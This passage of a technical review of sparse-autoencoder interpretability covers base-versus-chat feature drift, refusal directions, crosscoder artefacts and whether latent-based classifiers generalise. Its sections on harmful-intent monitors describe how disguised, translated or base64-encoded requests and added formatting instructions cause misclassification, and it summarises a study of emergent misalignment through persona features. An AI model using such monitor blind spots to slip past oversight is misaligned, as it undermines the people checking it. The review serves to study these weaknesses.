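This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two models share about 18 latents at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training has moved activity from some features to others.

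The result fits their hypothesis, but it has no baseline. In a TopK SAE, even a small change to the activation can push weak latents into or out of the top 100. Researchers could move base activations by the same distance in random directions and measure the intersection ratio again. If it were just as low, the change in latents would reflect the size of the difference between the models and would not be evidence of systematic drift.

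### How refusal looks through a base dictionary

Galichin and colleagues then used their base dictionary to study refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For each version of the model, they ranked latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They kept the top $k$ latents from each list and looked for the combination of these latents' directions that best matched the chat model's refusal direction.

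| Latents used | Similarity, chosen with the base model | Similarity, chosen with the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared on both models' lists. Interventions using the latents chosen with the chat model substantially changed how often it refused, while those chosen with the base model had much less effect. Galichin and colleagues take this as causal evidence that chat training repurposes existing features for refusal.

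Part of the difference between the columns comes from the design of the test. The researchers measured the refusal direction in the chat model, so latents chosen from that model's activations should fit the direction better. They also formatted the prompts differently for the two models because the base model has no chat template. Some latents on the chat list may respond to the template.

Even the best similarity, 0.51, accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, someone could reach a similarity of about 0.5 by combining the 64 closest of 65,536 random directions. Galichin and colleagues didn't have this advantage because they chose their latents by activation, not closeness. But to show that the fit is specific to refusal, they would also need to try the method on unrelated target directions.

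The intervention shows that the combined direction affects refusal, but not that each latent has the same meaning in both models.

The choice of training text may also explain the modest similarity, since further training on chat text improved Yeo and colleagues' reconstructions of the same model's refusal direction. Some of the apparent drift across many latents could therefore come from something missing from the SlimPajama dictionary.

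### Why good transfer can't rule out new features

A base dictionary can hide a new feature by describing it as a combination of old ones. Suppose the base model has two features with orthonormal directions $a$ and $b$, and chat training creates a new feature with direction

$$n = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

When the new feature is active at strength $z$, a dictionary with latents for $a$ and $b$ reconstructs it exactly by giving each an activation of $z/\sqrt{2}$, so chat training appears to have activated two old features in a new context. The activation alone can't distinguish this from genuine drift. Researchers would have to test whether later layers respond to $a$ and $b$ separately or only to their combination.

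If the dictionary can't represent a new feature, the added error may be too small to notice. Suppose a new feature occurs on 1% of tokens and accounts for 10% of the variance there. Missing it entirely would add about 0.1 percentage points to the unexplained variance, assuming variance is spread evenly across tokens. The 2% to 3% loss from switching to the chat model could include many such omissions.

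Poor transfer doesn't prove that a model has new features either. If training had rotated every activation in the same way, the base dictionary would fail even though the features and their relationships hadn't changed. Rotating the dictionary in the same way would make it work as well as it did on the base model. The failure for Gemma v1 2B could involve a change of this kind, new features, or both.

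### Training one dictionary on both models

Crosscoders address part of this problem by learning from both models at once. Anthropic researchers introduced this use of them in 2024. The version for comparing a base and a chat model runs both on the same text and gives each latent one shared activation but two directions:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

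The directions can have any length. If a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative difference in length:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

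A latent with a value near 0.5 is shared by the two models, and one with a value above 0.9 is classed as chat-only. A latent with a length of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model has a value of exactly 0.9.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many chat-only latents were artefacts of the sparsity penalty. The original design penalises a latent's activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors.

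In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base direction. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.2. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$, to 0.9 and 0. The latent then looks chat-only even though the base model also represents the concept.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. A shared latent with activation 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation 1 and a direction of length 1, together have the same penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

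They developed Latent Scaling to detect both problems. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and another that best fits the chat model's. A base-to-chat ratio near 0 supports calling the latent chat-specific, while a ratio near 1 suggests that both models represent it equally. Repeating the calculation on the base reconstruction and on its error shows which problem occurred, because decoupling leaves the missing information in the reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error.

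In crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents found by the original design failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. It doesn't penalize the length of a direction, and it limits how many latents can be active, so a pair of separate latents for the two models uses two of the available places, while a shared latent uses one.

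The surviving latents also helped explain the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting predictions near the start of each reply with the chat model's usual ones. Among the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents, adding the top half reduced the difference by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. The latents had recognisable meanings, such as false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and different triggers for refusal.

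The crosscoder still missed much of the information about the chat model's behaviour. Over full replies, all its latents together reduced the difference between the base and chat models by 59%, and its reconstruction error on chat activations contained at least as much of this information as the latents did.

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoder on a mixture of web and chat text, and 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, such as turn markers. A crosscoder trained only on web pages would have had little chance to learn these latents, and might have made chat training seem less important than it is.

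### Why crosscoders don't settle the question

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates in new places. Suppose the base and chat models both have a feature for danger, with direction $a$, but only the chat model activates it on the turn marker after a harmful request. Since a crosscoder latent has the same activation for both models, it can represent this difference with direction $a$ for the chat model and zero for the base model. The crosscoder then has a chat-only latent, whereas a base SAE would show an old latent activating in a new place.

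The evidence for chat-only latents and for feature drift may therefore come from the same changes. Researchers could test this by comparing each chat-only direction with the latents of a base dictionary. A close match would suggest drift, but finding none could just mean that the feature was rare in the base dictionary's training text, so the base dictionary should also be trained on chat text, as one of the SAEs in the refusal experiment was.

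Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing is another way to separate the effects of the text from those of the model. Researchers start with an SAE trained on the base model and its usual text, then continue training it in two stages. They change the text first and the model second in one run, and reverse the order in another. Because each stage starts from the previous dictionary, they can follow each latent and measure how far its direction moves.

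A latent that moves when only the model changes is more likely to reflect something the new training affected than one that moves when the text changes. Using both routes also covers the further-trained model on the original text, a combination missing from Galichin and colleagues' reconstruction test. But latents can stay close to their starting directions after a short training stage, so a small movement is weak evidence that the corresponding feature hasn't changed.

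### Following a persona through further training

Transfer is most useful when researchers want to know whether training has strengthened something the base model already had. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses transfer this way to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

The researchers used the same GPT-4o dictionary before and after this training, so they could see directly that latents for misaligned personas had become more active. With a separate dictionary for each version, they would first have had to match latents between the two dictionaries, and many might have had no match even if the model had barely changed.

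Galichin and colleagues see these results as further support for drift. They also cite work in which training a model to reason amplified a direction for backtracking, or reconsidering an earlier step, that already existed in the base model. Both examples show that training can reuse old features. But they can't show how often it creates new ones, because a search through a base model's dictionary is more likely to find changes that its latents can already describe.

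### The text behind public dictionaries

Anyone who downloads a public dictionary gets its developers' choice of training text as well as their choice of model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on SlimPajama. The paper's own suite covers chat versions of Qwen3 but was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb.

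For *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the Gemma 3 family, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the base models' dictionaries on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining data. For the chat versions, they continued training these dictionaries on the chat models' own replies to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OASST1, another public collection of conversations. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the resulting dictionaries as tools for analysing chatbot behaviour.

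*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models using Alibaba's in-house pretraining data. Six are base models and one, Qwen3.5-27B, is a chat model.

| Suite | Model version | Text used to train the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Base | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Base | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Chat | The same, followed by chat prompts and Gemma's replies |
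| Qwen-Scope | Six base models, one chat model | In-house pretraining data |
| He and colleagues' suite | Chat | FineWeb-Edu |

The label "chat" on a dictionary can be misleading because it may refer only to the model, as in He and colleagues' suite, or to both the model and the text, as in Gemma Scope 2. The text could matter more than the model for studying refusals, as it did in the Qwen refusal experiment. Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries are closer to the intended use, but McDougall and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on pretraining text, so those scores don't measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct chats.

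Many suites also leave out the unusual activations that caused trouble in the first transfer tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens. *Qwen-Scope* filters out activations with extremely large norms, which often come from the first token of a text. Applying these dictionaries to every token may therefore produce large errors on the ones the developers left out.

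The suite from He and colleagues offers some evidence that a dictionary trained on web text can contain a direction relevant to refusal. They found a latent in their Qwen3-4B dictionary and added its direction to the chat model's activations. On XSTest, a set of prompts for testing refusals, the model's refusal rate rose from 68.5% to 95.0% for unsafe prompts, but also from 3.2% to 51.6% for safe ones. They added the direction whether or not the latent would have fired on the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the latent detects harmful requests.

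## Detecting known concepts in unfamiliar text

A latent usually gets its label from a small number of texts in one corpus. Researchers who use the latent as a monitor then rely on that label for very different text, such as messages in another language or disguised harmful requests. In the tests so far, single latents have often lost accuracy on unfamiliar text, and simple classifiers trained on the raw activations have usually done better. But a poor score can mean that the dictionary lacks the concept, that the label is wrong, or that the model itself represents the concept differently in the new text.

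### A neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) warned early on about labels based on a single corpus. They studied neurons (single numbers in the activations) of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in one corpus would share a clear theme, but the neuron's strongest sentences in another corpus could share a different one. A neuron could therefore seem to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex.

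"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, which each cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to both recipes and chess moves. In a collection of cookbooks, all its strongest examples would be recipes, so it would look like a recipe neuron.

The same thing happened with combinations of neurons, so using directions instead of single neurons doesn't remove the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that track a concept everywhere from those that track it only within one dataset or one region of the activation space. They advise testing on several datasets.

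A mixed corpus offers some protection against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew each set of examples from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes consistent behaviour more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Linear probes and latent classifiers

To measure how well a latent marks a concept, researchers compare it with a linear probe, which they train on labelled activations. For an activation $x$, the probe calculates

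$$w \cdot x + b$$

and predicts that the concept is present if the result is above zero. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A classifier built on latent $i$ uses

$$\alpha f_i(x) + \beta$$

and training chooses only $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, the probe has 3,585 adjustable values and the latent classifier has two.

Before the SAE applies its threshold, a latent's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, like the output of a linear probe. A single-latent classifier is therefore much like a linear probe whose direction is limited to a fixed list. A well-fitted probe should do at least as well as this classifier on the kind of text used for training.

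A latent may work better than a probe on unfamiliar text. If every harmful example in the probe's training data ends in a full stop and every harmless one in a question mark, the probe can learn to rely on punctuation, which doesn't affect a latent that responds only to harm.

Many studies report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

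### Can the model answer the question?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that mark answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2. They selected the best latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, then tested them on other datasets. The table shows the results for the later layer, 31.

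| Dataset | What makes an item unanswerable | Test examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage lacks the answer | 1,800 | Best latents about 80% accurate, probe about 90% |
| IDK | The same, often with a very short passage | 484 | A few latents match the probe |
| BoolQ | The passage doesn't settle a yes/no question | 2,000 | Latents do badly |
| Equations | A variable has no given value | 2,000 | Several latents and the probe do well |
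| Celebrities | The question asks the age of someone with a made-up name | 600 | A few latents do well, the probe badly |

The conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that the latents' transfer ranged from almost random to better than the probes'. Heindrich and colleagues fitted ten probes to different samples of SQuAD, and the probes' scores on the other datasets also varied strongly. Rewording the SQuAD prompts made little difference to latents or probes, so the failures probably come from larger changes in the questions.

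When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found that the dictionary did contain latents with over 80% accuracy for every dataset, but for layer 20 they note that these weren't the ones the SQuAD search had selected. These scores are unlikely to be luck. Even on the smallest dataset, the best of 131,000 useless latents would be right only about 60% of the time, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable items. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on unfamiliar data the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

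Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the SAE's training objective and feature splitting cause the problem. The model may also not represent answerability as a single concept. It could use quite different features for a variable with no value and for an unfamiliar name, in which case no single latent should work on every dataset.

The main results also use each latent's value before the threshold is applied, because many latents didn't fire on these questions. Relying only on latents that fire would leave fewer useful ones, although some of those still transferred well.

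### Harmful requests in new forms

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar text. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts from other datasets, including harmful requests disguised in new ways. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as instructions to list synonyms for words in an alarming text.

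The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Single latents couldn't fit even the training prompts well. Groups of about 20 latents fit them well and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training on chat text closed about half the gap to the probe, and it especially helped single latents.

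The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These performed worse than probes on the real activations, by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat text reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. The researchers take the gap as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information, but a probe on the reconstructions could also have learned a shortcut that stopped working on the new prompts. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would show how much information the SAE had discarded.

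Latents did help the researchers find shortcuts in their data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated them from the harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued online that these results don't show whether an SAE has found the model's concepts. He said that even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers than a linear probe, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He would prefer tests in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still implies that the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because harmful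 intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAE is poor.

Training the dictionary on chat text improved the results with the same model and task, which suggests that the original dictionary was part of the problem. Marks is right, though, that a dictionary isn't necessarily wrong because it does worse than a probe.

### Adding relevant text to the SAE's corpus

Anthropic researchers had more success with classifiers that could use many latents at once. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless requests in one scientific field. They tested the classifiers on other synthetic datasets and one written by people. They describe the work as preliminary.

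One test set contained prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. The latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for a classifier using raw activations. The gap was larger than on the original prompts, so the latents seemed to transfer better here. The SAE's training corpus was 90% text from the relevant field.

Increasing the share of relevant text in the SAE's corpus improved the scores on every test set except the human-written one. The added text was synthetic, as were the test sets that improved, so the SAE may have learned the style of synthetic prompts as well as their subject. If so, it has the same problem as the medical dictionaries trained on exam questions. A larger human-written test set would help separate the two effects.

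The classifiers worked best when the researchers used turn markers consistently in the text for the language model, the SAE and the classifier. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt gave latents their advantage on synthetic prompts, but using only the value on the last token worked better on the human-written set.

A latent can lead a classifier to wrong answers even when its label is accurate. One latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, which occurred mostly in harmless training prompts, so the classifier associated it with harmlessness. When the researchers added such instructions to harmful prompts, both the latent classifier and the one using raw activations rated almost all of them as harmless.

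Simpler methods may provide some of the apparent advantages of SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, obtained similar results with simple baselines when looking for spurious correlations and when training classifiers on several tokens. They also report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE classifiers don't consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions.

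### The same sentence in another language

Translation changes a text while keeping its meaning almost the same. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests Gemma-3-27B with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian.

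For each pair of sentences, Karne measured the overlap between the sets of active latents, using the same ratio as the feature-drift study but only on the last token. The table shows the average over all layers.

| What differs between the sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (two forms of Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
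| Language, alphabet and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

With 15 latents active on each sentence, an overlap of 0.39 means that two sentences share about eight latents, while 0.13 means they share three or four. Many latents therefore respond to something that stays the same in translation. Karne found a similar pattern in smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

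The shared latents may not all represent what the sentence is about. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined latents that were active in at least four of six languages just before the answer to a reasoning problem. The most consistent ones marked punctuation, phrases that introduce an answer, and the start of a step. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also reports that the set of active latents doesn't change in line with how much people think the meaning has changed, so overlap is only a rough measure of shared meaning.

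Karne then tested individual labels, using only latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian versions of the same sentences up to four times as often as on reworded English, a weakness their labels did not indicate. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Serbian in the Latin alphabet, although the words were identical.

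The fourfold difference is probably too high, as Karne notes, because selecting latents with English and Russian gives those languages an advantage. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem. Some misses could also occur because the latent's value falls just below its threshold. Comparing the values before the threshold is applied would show whether the concept had disappeared or only weakened.

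Karne suggests that the labels reflect how latents behave on the languages and scripts most common in the model's training data. The SAE's training data could have the same effect, because Gemma Scope 2's base SAEs were trained on text like Gemma's pretraining data, which probably included little text in the less common languages.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found many latents that respond to only one language, mostly in middle to late layers, and showed that they influence the language of the model's output. If the label of such a latent gives its topic but not its language, the latent will appear to fail on translated text even though it works as it did before.

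### A refusal latent that changes sign

A latent in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B predicted refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. The test used 200 prompts and their machine translations, and an AI judge decided from the first 30 tokens of each reply whether the model had refused. Japanese refusals may begin with a polite preamble, so 30 tokens might not be enough to reach the refusal itself.

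The latent also came from a search through a large dictionary. Its correlation with refusal in English had a p-value of 0.014, so an unrelated latent would correlate at least this strongly 1.4% of the time. Among 1,000 unrelated latents, about 14 would do so, and around half of those would have the opposite sign in Japanese. The Japanese correlation was stronger than this, but it is still one example from many latents and three translated languages.

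Even if the sign change is real, the model may not represent refusal differently in Japanese. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the refusal direction itself carries over between languages. Adding the latent's direction to activations in both languages and measuring refusals would be a better test than a correlation.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

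Text can also be unfamiliar because it combines known concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated activations. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. SAEs did badly on the new combinations.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation. The algorithm didn't close the gap when it used the directions the SAE had learned, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true directions. The main problem was therefore the learned directions, many of which were substantially wrong.

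This fits the earlier calculation for features that always appear together, since a better encoder can't separate them once the dictionary has merged them. But the clearest evidence comes from simulations, because researchers don't know the true directions in a real model.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that linear probes can fail on new combinations of concepts. They estimate that if a model has a million concepts with 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many language models have only a few thousand dimensions. Harmful intent, which a linear probe detected almost perfectly, may therefore be easier to detect than many other concepts.

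In work on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee reliable detection. A classifier can reject everything unfamiliar and still miss many examples of the concept it should detect.

### Telling the causes apart

A linear probe helps show whether a failure comes from the dictionary or the model. Researchers can fit the probe on familiar text and apply it to the new text, then search for the best latent on both.

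| Cause of failure | Probe fitted to familiar text | Search for a better latent |
|---|---|---|
| The concept has no latent | Works on the new text | Finds none that works well on either kind |
| The latent has the wrong label | Works on the new text | May find another latent that works on both |
| The model represents the concept differently | Fails, but a probe fitted to the new text works | May find different latents for each kind |

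If a probe fitted to the new text also fails, the model may not represent the concept there, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

These results can mislead when a probe relies on a shortcut, because the probe will then fail on new text even if the model represents the concept the same way. Researchers can check for this by changing activations along the probe's direction in both familiar and new text. If this changes the model's behaviour in only one of them, it is more likely that the model represents the concept differently in the two.

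To detect a wrong label, researchers need a test that distinguishes it from other explanations of what activates the latent. For a latent labelled "harmful requests", they could write harmful requests without alarming words and harmless texts with alarming words. If the latent activates on the alarming words whether or not the request is harmful, it needs a new label. The dictionary could also lack a latent for harmful requests, so a wrong label and a missing latent can occur together.

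In the DeepMind study, the probe worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts, so a change in how the model represents harmful intent is unlikely to explain the latents' failure. In the answerability experiments, however, probes fitted to SQuAD also failed on some datasets where other latents worked. This suggests that either the model uses different features for different kinds of question or the probes learned shortcuts.

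Researchers could start by training a probe on English and testing it on the Serbian sentences. If the probe worked, they could train a second SAE on the same model, using much more Serbian text. If the misses then became much rarer, the first SAE's corpus would be the likely cause of the misses.

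## Control experiments: does a latent describe the model or the text?

A latent that fires on the right texts in every language could still be an artefact of the text. Detection tests only compare a latent's activations with properties of the text, and those properties can affect the activations even if the model never uses them. Researchers have therefore tried other controls, such as replacing the trained model or parts of the dictionary with random numbers, or changing a latent and observing the model's output. Some have begun to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations.

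### Structure that the model never uses

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, argue that methods which look at each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, not the features that the model's own computations use. Their argument has four steps:

1. Text contains far more statistical structure than a finite model can learn to use.
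2. Activations are mathematical transformations of the text, so some of the unused structure carries over into them.
3. An SAE learns whatever latents describe the activations accurately and sparsely. Its loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with them.
4. Some latents will therefore describe structure that the model doesn't use, and the activations alone can't show which ones.

One of their examples is a model that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, although every point in the data lies on a complicated curve. Suppose the model computes $2x + y$ and the curve is a circle. As in the earlier example of calendar dates, an SAE could use twelve latents, each firing on one arc of the circle, but the arcs play no part in computing $2x + y$. If the data instead contained only points with one number positive and the other zero, two latents would be enough, so the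 dictionary would change even though the model had not.

The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute, although a layer can also discard information. But it doesn't show whether a few or most of the latents in a real dictionary are artefacts.

Unused structure can also come from the model itself. In another of their examples, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only one combination of their outputs. The other nine dimensions of the activations are by-products. An SAE would probably learn several directions, none of which is the one the next layer reads. Training it on a different corpus wouldn't fix this.

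### Replies to the argument

One reader of the post reported that gradients reveal the right direction in the $x^2$ example. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in each activation. Others suggested training dictionaries on these effects as well as on activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this is promising, but say it supports their point, because it uses information about the model's computation.

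Another reader thought it mattered little if an SAE divides concepts differently from the model. If the SAE has one latent for each coloured shape, as in the earlier example, researchers can still work out the effect of "red" from the latents for red shapes. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, since every feature is also a combination of neurons. The reader replied that latents are useful because people can understand them. This is a reasonable defence of latents that divide the model's concepts differently, but not of text artefacts, which have no counterpart in the model.

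Several readers said the argument didn't justify the title. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that the argument isn't conclusive, and point out that the title includes the word "may".

### SAEs trained on random models

If latents can describe the text rather than the model, an SAE should find interpretable latents even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, using five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights or in their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

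| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Used the model as released |
| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Random weights | Replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Did the same, but kept the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Random input | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred |

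For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other examples had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the random-input control were close to chance. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models gave similar results, so the overlap isn't due to too little training.

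Loss recovered can't settle the question, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

The measure that did separate the models was how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $q_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models and didn't rise in this way, which suggests that most of their latents responded to particular words or word fragments.

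For example, a latent in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers". Its activation stayed between 13.0 and 13.1 in texts about a tennis club, training simulators and sports shoes. Another random version had a latent for "Stark" that fired on Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark.

Only the trained model had latents that both fired on many different tokens (high entropy) and had accurate descriptions. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the random-input control had high entropy too.

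### What the random models rule out

The experiment shows that good reconstruction and accurate descriptions are not enough to conclude, as people often do, that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim only this much. The experiment doesn't show that latents from trained models are artefacts, because two dictionaries can have the same average score even if one has mostly latents for single words and the other includes latents for abstract concepts.

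They also note that a random network still transforms its input, and that an SAE might describe this transformation accurately. The "trainers" latent probably matches a direction in the activations, but the network hasn't learned to use that direction to predict text.

In some settings, description scores do separate trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference for their one-layer transformer, consistent with the gap in the smallest Pythia models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because meaningful concepts, such as particular words, tend to be rare in the data. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare.

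### Why text structure survives random weights

A random network still gives each token the same embedding every time. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is a list of mostly zero strengths and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths $z$ are the same. A word that occurs on one token in a thousand still adds its own direction to one activation in a thousand, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. The residual stream probably helps too, because each layer adds to the token's embedding instead of replacing it.

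Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could make its input look sparser. Its outputs were almost as sparse for pure noise as for input with a sparse structure. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the network's design rather than the text, and the researchers leave open which matters more. The random-input control suggests that accurate descriptions require consistent embeddings, since without them even trained weights gave scores close to chance.

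### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the opposite control, keeping the trained model and making part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so a random direction determined which texts activated each latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

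The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with about 74,000 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. Explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more.

| SAE | Explained variance | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
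| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Descriptions of latents from the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the fully trained one. On tests that use the single best latent to identify a concept, where guessing would score 0.50, the SAE with a frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

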